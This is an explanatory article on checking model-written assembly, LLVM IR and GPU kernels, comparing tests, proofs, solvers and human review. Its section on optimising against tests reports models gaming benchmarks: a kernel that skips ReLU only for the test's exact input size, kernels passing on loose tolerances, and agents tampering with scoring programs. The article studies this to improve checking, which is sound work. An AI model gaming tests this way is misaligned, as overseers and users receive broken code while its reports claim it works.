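# Correcting model-written low-level code with human inspectors, symbolic solvers and reasoning models: what each repair guarantees

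## What does it mean for low-level code to be correct?

Low-level code is program text close to what a processor executes. The term covers assembly (the readable form of machine instructions), the intermediate code that compilers pass from one stage to the next, and programs for graphics processors (GPUs). Compilers produce most of it, and specialists write some by hand. Language models now write it too, often by translating a program from one processor family to another (transpilation), but their output can have valid syntax and still compute the wrong result.

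*Guaranteed Guess* (Heakl, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to correct low-level code after a model has written it. A person can inspect the code, a symbolic solver (a program that reasons about formulas instead of running the code) can fill in or check parts of it, or a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers) can revise it. People can also combine these methods. How much we know about the code afterwards depends heavily on the method, and comparing the methods requires an exact definition of "correct".

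### Registers, instruction sets and compilers

A processor does its arithmetic in registers, a small set of slots inside the chip that each hold one number. The RISC-V (2022) manual describes an openly published processor design whose basic 32-bit version has 32 registers of 32 bits each. One of these always holds zero, and a separate program counter holds the address of the current instruction. Everything else sits in memory, a far larger row of numbered cells, and the program has to move values between memory and the registers. Each instruction performs a small step, such as adding two registers, loading a value from memory, or jumping to another place in the program if a certain register holds zero.

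The instruction set is the list of instructions and registers that a family of processors offers. *From CISC to RISC* (Heakl, Abi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the contract between hardware and software, which has let engineers improve each side independently. A program for Arm or RISC-V needs more instructions than one for x86, which Intel and AMD processors use, because each instruction does less. The families also differ in how many registers they have, which instructions can access memory, and whether a program can change the lowest 8 bits of a register without changing the rest. Because of these differences, a translator can't convert a program one instruction at a time.

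Most assembly comes out of a compiler, and its structure depends on the optimisation level. At -O0 the compiler does almost no optimisation. According to GCC's *Optimization Levels*, the statements of the source stay independent of each other, so a programmer can halt the program between two statements, change a variable, and get exactly the result they would expect from the source code. At -O2 the compiler spends more time and produces faster code. It keeps values in registers, merges steps and moves instructions around, so blocks of assembly no longer correspond neatly to source lines.

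Many compilers translate source code into an intermediate representation before producing assembly. The best known is LLVM IR, which the LLVM compiler project uses through all phases of compilation for languages such as C, C++, Rust and Swift. People can read and write it as text. It looks like assembly for an idealised machine: every value has a type with an exact width, such as `i32` for a 32-bit integer, and every name gets its value only once. For example, the line `%r = sdiv i32 %x, 4` divides x by 4.

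People find real assembly much harder to read than this. In *Guess & Sketch*, Lee, Mahmoud and colleagues (2023) cite the lack of variable names and the detailed control of machine state that assembly requires. To know what register `r2` means on line 80, a reader has to work out which earlier line last wrote to it, and on line 90 it may hold something unrelated. Only the choice of instruction shows whether a number is signed.

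### Dividing by four

A very small C function is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

```c
int quarter(int x) { return x / 4; }
```

Processors divide slowly, so compilers avoid division where they can. Shifting a binary number right by two places drops its last two bits, which divides it by four, much as dropping the last digit of a decimal number divides it by ten. A signed right shift fills the empty places at the top with copies of the sign bit, which keeps negative numbers negative, but it always rounds down. Halving −5 this way gives −3, and halving −7 gives −4, as the University of North Dakota's *SHR instruction* course page notes. Integer division in C rounds towards zero, so −5/2 is −2. Shifting −1, whose bits are all ones, always gives −1, whereas −1/4 in C is 0.

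The remedy is to nudge negative numbers upwards first. The rule in Santa Clara University's *Integer Division by a Constant* (2024) is to add 2ᴺ − 1 to a negative number and then shift right by N, which for division by 4 means adding 3 and shifting by 2. Matt Godbolt (2025), in *Division*, shows the four x86 instructions that a compiler emits for x/512, with 511 and 9 as the constants. With the constants for x/4 they become:

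```
test   edi, edi       ; is x negative?
lea    eax, [rdi+3]   ; eax = x + 3
cmovns eax, edi       ; if x is not negative, eax = x
sar    eax, 2         ; shift right by 2, copying the sign bit
```

Here `edi` is the register in which x arrives and `eax` the one in which the result leaves.

Two faulty versions of this code will serve as examples. Version A has a 1 in place of the 2 in the last line. Heakl, Abi and colleagues found this mistake in the output of a model they had trained to translate x86 into Arm. The output shifted by 1, which divides by 2, but the program needed to divide by 4. Version B shifts by 2 but leaves out the addition. According to O'Reilly's *10-1. Signed Division by a Known Power of 2*, a section of the programmers' handbook *Hacker's Delight*, many people have apparently assumed that the shift alone is enough.

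| x | Correct code | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| −8 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

Version A handles only six of the 2³² possible inputs correctly (−5, −4, −3, −2, 0 and 1), so nearly any test exposes the bug. Version B is correct for every non-negative number and every multiple of 4, which together make up five eighths of all inputs. Someone who tests it only on positive numbers will find no errors.

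### Specification and equivalence

To call version B wrong, one needs something to hold it against. A specification is an exact statement of what a program must do. Writing one is often the hardest part of checking software, but translation has a convenience here: the source program already is one. Lee and colleagues use it in just this way. They treat a program as a function P from a set D of possible inputs to a result, which is either an integer or a failure, and call two programs P and Q equivalent if

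for all d in D, P(d) = Q(d).

The definition refers only to results, so two equivalent programs may look nothing alike. *Hacker's Delight* gives another correct method for dividing by 4, which never tests whether x is negative. It shifts x right by 1, filling with copies of the sign bit, then shifts the result right by 30, filling with zeros. This leaves 3 if x was negative and 0 otherwise. Adding this to x and shifting right by 2 gives the answer. Version A is wrong, yet it differs from the correct code by only one character. Textual similarity to a known correct answer is therefore weak evidence of whether a program is equivalent to it.

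A single input on which the results differ, a counterexample, is enough to refute equivalence. For version B, x = −1 will do.

Treating P's output as one integer is a simplification. Real functions also write to memory, and the specification must define which of their effects count toward correctness, usually excluding speed. When the source code is the specification, a correct translation preserves the source's mistakes, so if the programmer typed 4 as the divisor but meant 5, the translation also divides by 4.

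### Undefined behaviour and refinement

Equivalence is too strict for most compiled code because programming languages leave some cases open. C does not define what happens when a program divides by zero or when the sum of two signed integers is too large for its type. LLVM's manual on such undefined behaviour gives two reasons for having it. Nobody much cares what the result of a division by zero is, so the designers don't specify one, and the optimiser can assume that these cases never arise.

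The processor does something in every case. RISC-V's *"M" Extension for Integer Multiplication and Division* specifies that division by zero returns a number with all bits set, which is −1 for a signed integer. So the C function x/y has no defined result for y = 0, but its compiled form returns −1. The two are not equivalent in any straightforward sense, even though the compiler translated the function correctly.

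A new program is a correct replacement for an old one if it refines it, meaning that the old program allowed every behaviour of the new one. A transformation may therefore make code more defined, but not less. *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr's introduction to their checker for LLVM code, illustrates this with two functions on 16-bit integers. The first returns x/y. The second returns 8888 if y is 0 and x/y otherwise. The second refines the first because the first allows any behaviour when y is 0, including returning 8888. The first does not refine the second, because a program that relied on getting 8888 would have undefined behaviour after the swap.

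LLVM IR complicates this a little by having two grades of undefined behaviour. The immediate kind, such as division by zero, releases the whole program from its obligations, and the compiler may even delete output that would have appeared before the fatal instruction. The deferred kind only spoils a value. An addition carrying the mark `nsw` ("no signed wrap") that overflows yields a so-called poison value, which spreads through later arithmetic but does no harm if nothing uses it. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, accordingly define refinement by cases, for every input:

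- If the source function triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return any value, poison included, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value, again without triggering immediate undefined behaviour.

When no undefined behaviour occurs, only the last case remains, and refinement is the same as equivalence. For example, dividing any ordinary integer x by 4 never causes undefined behaviour, because the divisor is not zero and signed division overflows only when the most negative number is divided by −1.

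A careless rewrite can introduce undefined behaviour. Suppose someone translates the four correct x86 instructions back into C: compute `t = x + 3`, pick `t` if x is negative and x otherwise, then shift the pick right by 2. On the processor, the addition wraps around for the three largest values of x, and the next instruction discards the result. In C, the overflow is undefined behaviour even if nothing uses `t`, so the copy has no defined behaviour for those three inputs and does not refine `x / 4`. The same steps are fine in LLVM IR, because the overflow only poisons `t` and the selection discards it. A human reader or a handful of tests would probably miss an error that affects only three inputs out of four billion.

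### What a checker can and cannot decide

Here, a checker is anything that takes two programs and accepts or rejects the claim that one is equivalent to (or refines) the other. It is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true one. A checker can trivially be sound by rejecting every claim, or complete by accepting every claim. Running both programs on a list of test inputs is complete, since equivalent programs agree on any list, but unsound, as version B shows. The literature doesn't use these terms uniformly. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses "soundness" to mean the absence of false alarms, which makes sense for a tool meant mainly to find bugs, because the claim being judged is then "this is a bug".

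No checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish for all programs. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any program is equivalent to `quarter`, which returns x/4. For any program M and input i, we could build a new program that runs M on i, ignores the outcome, and then returns x/4. The new program is equivalent to `quarter` if and only if M eventually stops on i. The algorithm could therefore decide whether any program stops on any input. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already shown no algorithm can solve.

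Rice's theorem rules out one procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out checking a particular pair. The correct machine code for x/4 has no loops and 2³² possible inputs, so an ordinary computer can run it on all of them in less than a minute. This approach soon becomes impractical, because two 32-bit arguments have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take more than 500 years to test at a billion per second.

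A proof covers all the inputs at once. For x ≥ 0, the code only shifts, and rounding down gives the same result as rounding towards zero. For negative x, let x = −4q − r, with q ≥ 0 and r between 0 and 3. C's answer is −q. The code computes (−4q − r + 3)/4 rounded down, which equals −q plus (3 − r)/4 rounded down. Since 3 − r lies between 0 and 3, the second term is 0, so the answers agree. (The addition cannot overflow, because x is negative.) Version B omits the 3, so the second term becomes −r/4 rounded down, which is −1 unless r is 0. Attempting the proof therefore also shows that version B fails on exactly the negative inputs that are not multiples of 4.

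Automatic checkers fall between these extremes. Some restrict the question to make it decidable, for instance by following a loop for only a fixed number of iterations, but the computation can still take far too long. Lopes and Regehr note in the discussion under their post that their checker often times out even though the problem it solves is decidable. Common causes are floating-point arithmetic, wide integer divisions and complicated memory operations. A checker that times out is still sound, because it has not accepted anything, but it leaves the question unanswered.

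### The four parts of a guarantee

A claim that repaired code is "guaranteed" has four parts: the property that holds, the inputs for which it holds, the assumptions behind it, and who or what checked it. Three claims about `quarter` share a property, that the machine code returns what `x / 4` returns in C, but differ in their inputs, assumptions and checkers.

| Evidence | Inputs covered | Assumptions | Checker |
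|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on x = 0 to 999 | Those 1,000 values | The result depends only on x | The test program |
| A run on every x | All 2³² values | The result depends only on x | The test program |
| The proof above | All 2³² values | The instructions do what the processor's manual lays down | Whoever follows the algebra |

Version B passes the tests in the first row and fails the checks in the other two. The second and third rows cover the same inputs but rely on different assumptions. The exhaustive run shows how the code behaves on the chip it ran on, including any faults in that chip, and doesn't require a description of what `sar` does. The proof holds for any chip that meets the contract, provided that the reader made no mistake and described the instructions correctly.

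Papers sometimes define correctness over more inputs than they check. Lee and colleagues define equivalence over all of D, but state among their limitations that they have no formal proof of it and checked only "a small finite set of inputs". Both statements are accurate, but a reader who remembers only the definition will greatly overestimate what has been established about the translated programs.

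## What errors do language models make in assembly, and what do passing tests rule out?

Unit tests are the usual evidence that a translated program works. Each one runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with a known answer. *Guaranteed Guess*, by Heakl and colleagues, presents a translator from x86 assembly to Arm and RISC-V, and the "guaranteed" in its title refers to such tests. Its error tables show in some detail what a language model gets wrong in assembly.

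### A translator trained on compiler output

Training data for this task is easy to produce because compilers can generate it. Heakl and colleagues collected about 1.3 million C and C++ programs, mostly from public GitHub projects, and compiled each one for x86 and for the target processors, at both -O0 and -O2. This gave them x86 assembly paired with matching Arm or RISC-V assembly. They used these pairs to train a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They also extended its vocabulary so that a register name such as `r1` is one token instead of two.

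They tested the result on two collections. The C version of HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. BringupBench has 65 complete programs of 85 to 5,751 lines, with about nine times as much text on average. A translation counts as correct only if it passes every test.

| Test collection and target | -O0 | -O2 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 64-bit Arm (ARMv8) | 99.39% | 45.12% |
| HumanEval, 32-bit Arm (ARMv5) | 93.71% | 50.30% |
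| BringupBench, 64-bit Arm (ARMv8) | 49.23% | 15.38% |

On 64-bit Arm, 163 of the 164 HumanEval translations passed without optimisation and 74 passed with it. On BringupBench, 32 of 65 passed without optimisation and 10 passed with it. Companies normally ship optimised code, so the optimised results matter more to anyone who wants to translate old software.

The score for RISC-V was 89.63%. Heakl and colleagues suspect that it was lower than the score for Arm because RISC-V assembly is less like x86. By a measure of overlapping text, RISC-V is 21% similar to x86, while 64-bit Arm is 40% similar. But CRT, the translator they had presented a year earlier in *From CISC to RISC*, did better on RISC-V (88.68%) than on 32-bit Arm (79.25%). In that paper, they suggested that RISC-V is easier because its instruction set is simpler. The two guesses imply opposite rankings of Arm and RISC-V, and neither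 paper tests them.

For comparison, Heakl and colleagues also ran general-purpose models. GPT-4o scored 10.3% on 64-bit Arm at -O0, and several small open models scored zero. Those figures are now out of date. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on GPU programming, and the best, GPT-5.5, solved 98.4% of the problems within five attempts. Binary translation has also improved. *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to convert x86-64 programs to 64-bit Arm before they run, with performance that rivals leading industrial tools.

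### Where the translations go wrong

Heakl and colleagues checked the BringupBench results by hand and found almost no syntax errors. They sorted the failing programs by type of error, and many programs fell under more than one type. The last column below adds when each type of error is normally detected.

| Error | Programs | Where it normally shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing function | 14 | Linking (joining the parts into one program) |
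| Wrong register | 13 | Running |
| Stack or memory error | 13 | Running |
| Program too long for the context window | 12 | Before running, because the output breaks off |
| Label used but never defined | 4 | Assembling or linking |
| Function written twice | 2 | Assembling |
| Wrong constant | 1 | Running |

These counts are approximate. They cover 38 different programs, although a score of 49.23% leaves only 33 failures.

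The context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, has to hold both the x86 input and the Arm output. Heakl and colleagues trained with a window of 16,000 tokens (word fragments) and extended it to about 32,700 for translation. Newer models have much longer windows, so this type of failure should mostly go away. Missing functions and undefined labels also do little harm, because the program won't build with the standard tools.

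Errors that go undetected until the program runs are more troublesome, because the faulty lines tend to look reasonable. A function keeps its local variables in an area of memory called the stack, at fixed distances from an address in a register. In one HumanEval translation, the model stored a value 404 bytes below the address in `fp`, then loaded it back from 20 bytes below the address in `r3`. In another, it left out an instruction that copied a number into `r0`, so the program multiplied the wrong pair of values.

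A third program had to compute the absolute difference of two numbers, |a − b|. A well-known method without a branch subtracts b from a, makes a mask from the sign bit of the difference, combines the difference with the mask by exclusive-or, and subtracts the mask. The model's version has the exclusive-or and the last subtraction, but it uses a − b in place of the mask and a in place of the difference. For a = 5 and b = 3, it returns 5 instead of 2. Someone who half remembers the method could easily miss the error.

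Wrong constants are rarer but are also silent errors. The wrong shift in version A, a CRT translation, also made a loop end too early. Another CRT translation subtracted 1 from an array index where the original subtracted 2, so it compared the wrong elements. A related error is swapping the operands of a subtraction, which reverses the sign of the result. Heakl and colleagues partly attribute errors with numbers to how models process them, often one digit at a time.

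Addressing errors, such as jumps to forbidden memory or addresses copied wrongly from the x86 code, made up 62.03% of CRT's errors. Register errors made up 14.11%, and the remaining 23.86% included invalid constants. Additional training reduced register errors by 21.45%, but addressing errors by only 7.67% and the rest by 1.39%. More training data of the same kind may therefore do little to reduce mistakes in constants.

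In code optimised at -O2, the model also sometimes misplaces `cbz`, an Arm instruction that jumps to another place if a register holds zero. If the `cbz` comes after an instruction that changes the register, it tests a different value, and the program takes the wrong path, but only for some inputs. Heakl and colleagues call this error hard to detect automatically, and it prompted their list of repair methods.

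### What the "testing guarantee" covers

*Guaranteed Guess* guarantees that the translation passed all the unit tests that came with the program. To show that these tests are thorough, Heakl and colleagues report line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. It averages 98.81% for HumanEval and 97.32% for BringupBench. They acknowledge that passing the tests cannot ensure full equivalence.

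These coverage percentages describe the original C programs because gcov counts lines of source code. They would be the same even if a translation contained a branch that the C code never had. Coverage also records only which lines ran, not which values went through them.

Version B can pass a test suite with full coverage. The C function `quarter` has a single line, so one test with x = 8 gives 100% line coverage, and version B passes that test and any other on a non-negative number. Measuring coverage on the assembly wouldn't help, because version B has no branches and every instruction runs in every test. Its fault is a missing instruction, which coverage tools can't detect because they only track instructions that are present.

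One of the translations that Heakl and colleagues list as functionally equivalent raises the same doubt. The original multiplies `r2` by `r3`, but the translation multiplies `r2` by 5, by shifting it left two places and adding `r2`. The two agree in general only if `r3` always holds 5 at that point. The surrounding code may well ensure this, but passing tests show only that it was true in the runs tested.

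### How many tests would be enough?

Random testing at least allows a calculation. Suppose a program gives wrong results on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. All n tests pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 1,000 tests all pass, the failure rate is therefore below 0.3% with 95% confidence, since at any higher rate all 1,000 would pass less than one time in twenty. For a function of one 32-bit integer, 0.3% is still nearly 13 million inputs.

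The bound holds only for the distribution that the inputs came from. Version B fails on three eighths of all 32-bit integers, so ten tests drawn evenly from the whole range miss the bug with probability (5/8)¹⁰, or about 0.9%. If the tester draws only non-negative numbers, even a billion tests miss it. The bound is then three in a billion, which is correct for non-negative inputs but not for all integers. The formula doesn't apply to hand-picked tests like those in HumanEval. Tests of 0, −1 and the largest and smallest integers may find more bugs than thousands of random draws would, but they give no bound on the failure rate.

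Some bugs are too rare for random testing to find reliably. To have a 95% chance of hitting a fault that affects three inputs out of 2³², a tester needs about 2³² random tests, as many as it would take to try every input once. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) reports a fault nearly this rare in a GPU program that mishandled only negative zero, which floating-point arithmetic distinguishes from ordinary zero. Trying every value of a 64-bit input is impractical, since it would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

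### What tests have over many proofs

A test, however, runs the finished program on a physical processor, so it can reveal faults that a proof based on the processor's manual would miss, such as a wrongly linked library or an error in the manual. For example, the proofs of Browne and colleagues assume that the exponential function gives identical results in the original program and the GPU version. Running both programs checks this assumption, but only for the inputs tried.

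The size of this advantage depends on where the tests run. For CRT, Heakl and colleagues ran the 64-bit Arm translations on an Apple M2 chip and the 32-bit ones on QEMU, a program that emulates other processors. The 32-bit results therefore also depend on QEMU emulating the processor correctly.

A failed test also gives the programmer a concrete input to start debugging from. Running the code shows how fast it is, which an equivalence proof does not cover. On an M2 Pro, the translations in *Guaranteed Guess* ran 1.73 times as fast as the x86 programs under Rosetta 2, Apple's translation software.

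### Optimising against the tests

The 3/n bound assumes that the program was finished before anyone drew the tests. Many pipelines instead generate several candidates and keep one that passes. If 20 candidates have unrelated bugs, each with a failure rate of 0.3%, then each has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests by luck. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Selection therefore weakens the evidence even if no candidate is tailored to the tests.

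Some model-written code passes its tests without being correct. KernelBench is a collection of 250 problems in which a model receives a program written with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and has to write a faster GPU program (a kernel) with the same output. The standard test fills the inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the prompt includes the code that generates them. One problem asks for ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's kernel returns the input unchanged if it has the exact dimensions used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216. No test input is negative, so its output is correct on the test, and the kernel appears to run 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

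This kernel has the same fault as version B, except that it computes ReLU correctly for inputs of any size other than the test's, so a tester who varied only the size would find nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard the shortcut as deliberate. Whether or not that is the right word, an ordinary bug would be unlikely to match the test's dimensions so exactly.

They added hidden tests that multiply the standard inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Some of these failures were honest mistakes. One kernel computed a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which was accurate enough for inputs between 0 and 1 but gave errors of up to 0.236 when the inputs were tripled. GPT-5.5's average speed relative to PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88 under the new rules,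 mostly because of a fairer speed comparison rather than the extra tests.

KernelBench can pass incorrect kernels in other ways too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the function relu(x − 2) is 0 for all the standard inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, so a program that always returns 0 passes. It estimates that the standard test overstates the correctness of generated kernels by 31% on the easiest level. The tolerance for rounding error can also be too loose. In one problem the correct outputs are all smaller than 0.000005, but the test accepts errors up to 0.0001, so a kernel that outputs only zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two generated kernels that skipped the computation and passed because of this tolerance.

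*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) reports the largest audit so far, which ran ten stricter checks on 2,638 machine-written kernels that a public system had already accepted. Of these, 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% failed in a way that no choice of rounding tolerance could account for. Most of the 39.5% are kernels that replace an infinity or a NaN (the marker for an invalid result) with an ordinary number, on inputs that the programmer may never have meant to support. Without that check, the two figures fall to 42.9% and 8.7%, and the lower one still means that about one accepted kernel in twelve is broken.

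Better tests help. The fuzzing (automatic testing on many varied inputs) in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) caught all nine faulty kernels in a set of 24 without rejecting a correct one. *RESOLVE* (2026) draws its inputs from ten families chosen to reach rare branches and awkward floating-point values. Hiding the tests from the model may matter as much. Among 453 fast kernels that passed the hidden tests, Zhang and colleagues found four that relied on features of the test inputs. When they regenerated these four with prompts that left out the inputs, the shortcuts no longer worked.

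Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat like this. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) cheat on ordinary jobs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, cheated in 8.0%.

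None of these scenarios tests assembly translation, so the rates may not carry over. If the lowest one did, a project that translated 10,000 functions would have about 80 that passed by gaming their tests. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the group behind KernelBench, has found that new exploits keep appearing after it closes the known ones, and that they are often harder to detect. Its *KernelBench v0.1* advises developers to inspect any high-scoring output carefully, even with every available automatic check in place.

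## How much can a human inspector find and fix?

Manual inspection needs no special tools, and programmers fall back on it when a test fails and nobody knows why. Heakl and colleagues suggest it for errors such as the misplaced `cbz`. They analysed more than 200 compiled programs by hand, but they don't report how long this took or how many errors they might have missed.

### Inspecting version B

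Suppose a model has written version B in the style of unoptimised code, where every variable has a place on the stack:

```
mov  DWORD PTR [rbp-4], edi   ; store x on the stack
mov  eax, DWORD PTR [rbp-4]   ; load it into eax
sar  eax, 2                   ; shift right by 2, copying the sign bit
```

An inspector begins by working out where each value is. The function receives `x` in `edi`. The first line stores it 4 bytes below the address in `rbp`, and the second loads it from the same place into `eax`. This check would expose an error like the one in the translation that stored a value at one offset and loaded it from another. In a longer function, the inspector also has to check that nothing overwrites the register or the stack slot between the store and the load, usually by keeping a table of registers on paper.

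The inspector next looks up `sar` in the processor manual. The instruction rounds down, but the division in the source rounds towards zero, so the inspector tries a negative number. For x = −1, the code returns −1 instead of 0.

The fix is to insert three instructions before the shift:

```
lea   edx, [rax+3]   ; edx = x + 3
test  eax, eax       ; is x negative?
cmovs eax, edx       ; if so, eax = x + 3
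```

This repair is easy to get wrong. The inspector has to know that the platform's calling convention (the rules about which registers a function must preserve) lets the function overwrite `edx`. `test` records the sign of x in a flag, a single bit that `cmovs` reads. `lea` doesn't affect flags but `add` does, so if someone puts the `test` first and then computes x + 3 with `add`, `cmovs` will respond to the sign of x + 3 instead. The function then fails on exactly six inputs: −1, −2, −3 and the three largest integers. The repair would have replaced a common fault with a very rare one, which a test of −1 would catch but random tests almost certainly wouldn't.

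Professionals avoid reading raw assembly where they can. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) studied 16 people who work out what compiled programs do. Nine of them used a decompiler, a tool that turns assembly back into something like C. They also renamed functions as they came to understand them, and looked up instructions in the documentation. Several knew that decompilers introduce inaccuracies but used them because the output is easier to read. An inspector who uses a decompiler depends on its accuracy too. If it displayed the shift in version B as a division by 4, the inspector would not see the bug.

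### How well people understand compiled code

The best recent measurements come from *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 24 experts and 24 novices two compiled programs, each with 26 functions and about 450 lines of code. Participants could read the assembly and decompiled code but couldn't run anything. They had to explain in writing how to access a protected file. Each person had a language model's help on one of the programs, chosen at random. Two researchers scored every explanation out of 8.

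Without a model, experts averaged 4.79 points and novices 3.12. Sessions lasted a little over an hour on average. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained at least one misunderstanding, where the person described the program wrongly or described something it didn't do. Half of these came from people working without a model.

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later gave the same two programs to nine language models and scored both the humans and the models out of 7.

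| Group | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The study ranked people by points per minute, and about half the human sessions included help from an older model. The three models in the table scored within one point of the top ten people on both programs. They took about 11 minutes per program, while the top ten people took 75 and 47 minutes. The other six models did worse. Skilled people can read compiled code very well, but most people in the study were far from that level.

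Neither study asked anyone to find a faulty instruction, so the scores aren't detection rates. Inspecting translated code is easier in one way, because the inspector can compare it with the source program, but it also demands more precision. Someone could earn full marks for understanding version B by correctly reporting that it divides by 4, without ever thinking about rounding.

### How many defects do reviewers catch?

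For detection rates we have to turn to ordinary source code. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes an early study of an IBM system in which inspectors found 38 defects per thousand lines and unit tests found 8. Inspection accounted for 82% of all defects found. The true detection rate is probably lower, because that total excludes defects nobody found. The comparison with tests may also be unfair, because if the inspectors went first, the tests could only find defects the inspectors had missed.

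In another experiment described there, the reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, while changes to the review process made almost no difference. Few programmers read assembly fluently, so reviewers are likely to miss more defects in it.

Even taking 82% at face value, inspection leaves a lot behind in code with many faults. If an inspector catches each fault with probability 0.82, independently of the others, the chance of catching all of n faults is

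0.82ⁿ.

For ten faults this is about 14%.

Paul and colleagues compared 516 Chromium OS code reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. The researchers assembled the two groups for comparison, so their sizes don't give a miss rate. According to the summary in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), reviewers did better when reviews lasted longer and worse when the change touched more directories. The study is observational, so longer reviews may not cause better detection, but the results fit the common-sense view that reviewers find less when they spread their attention over more code.

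### Reviewing what a model has written

Reviewers of model-written code often have a model's explanation of it, which can mislead them. In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, three participants each reported a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) that a model had suggested but that didn't exist. They spent more than twice the average time on the functions involved, so they didn't accept the claim out of haste. Participants who asked the model to look for vulnerabilities more often tended to understand the program less well, although they may have asked more because they were already confused.

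Novices with a model gained understanding almost twice as fast as novices without one, and about as fast as experts. Experts gained little overall. With a model, they were much faster on four functions that implement standard algorithms but slower on two custom ones. One expert admitted to being "less careful, relying a bit too much on the LLM support". The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and current ones would probably invent fewer flaws. But over-reliance may be no less of a problem, because people have less reason to check an assistant that is usually right.

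*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study of code review with a similar result. Expert developers who received model-written reviews found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones. The reviews drew their attention to different parts of the code, but didn't save them time or make them more confident.

The largest body of evidence on model-written repairs comes from Meta. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, describe an agent that starts from a failing test, searches the code, writes a patch, and revises it using the output of tests and static analysis (tools that look for errors without running the program). A patch reached an engineer only if the failing test now passed, a second model judged the patch acceptable, and Meta's usual automatic checks succeeded. The results for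 February to April 2025 were:

| Stage | Patches | Share of published |
|---|---|---|
| Published for review | 1,589 | 100% |
| Reviewed by an engineer | 1,285 | 81% |
| Accepted into the codebase | 405 | 25.5% |

Engineers accepted 31.5% of the patches they reviewed. Some of the other 68.5% may have been correct, because 47 of the 100 comments that the researchers sampled concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. Acceptance shows only that an engineer was satisfied with a patch, so some accepted patches may also be wrong.

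The comments show that engineers caught problems that the tests had missed. One patch would have removed a setting that a live program still used. Another changed the program when the mistake was a typo in the test. Nineteen of the comments were about partly correct patches, which engineers often completed themselves. One reviewer wrote that the agent had the right idea but had changed the expected status in the wrong way, and offered to go through the cases by hand. Reviewers also wrongly doubted correct changes. One initially thought that the agent was being "dumb" for disabling a check, then realised that it was right. None of this code was assembly, where I would expect reviewers to find such problems less often.

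The volume of model-written code makes errors harder to find and fix. Nobody reviewed 304 of Meta's patches, and some engineers passed patches on to colleagues because they didn't know the code. CodeRabbit announced in 2025 that AI-written code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code, but the company sells automated code review and has an interest in the result. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) includes the announcement among its industry sources. Even if models made no more errors per line than people, they write code far faster than anyone can read it. Participants in the study by Basque and colleagues took over an hour to partly understand about 450 lines. At that pace, the longest program in BringupBench, with 5,751 lines of C, would take about 15 hours, and its assembly is longer.

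### What CraftRTL shows about manual repair

Heakl and colleagues cite *CraftRTL* (Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) for their remark that inspection can repair such errors. *CraftRTL* is about training models to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and its experiments don't measure human inspection.

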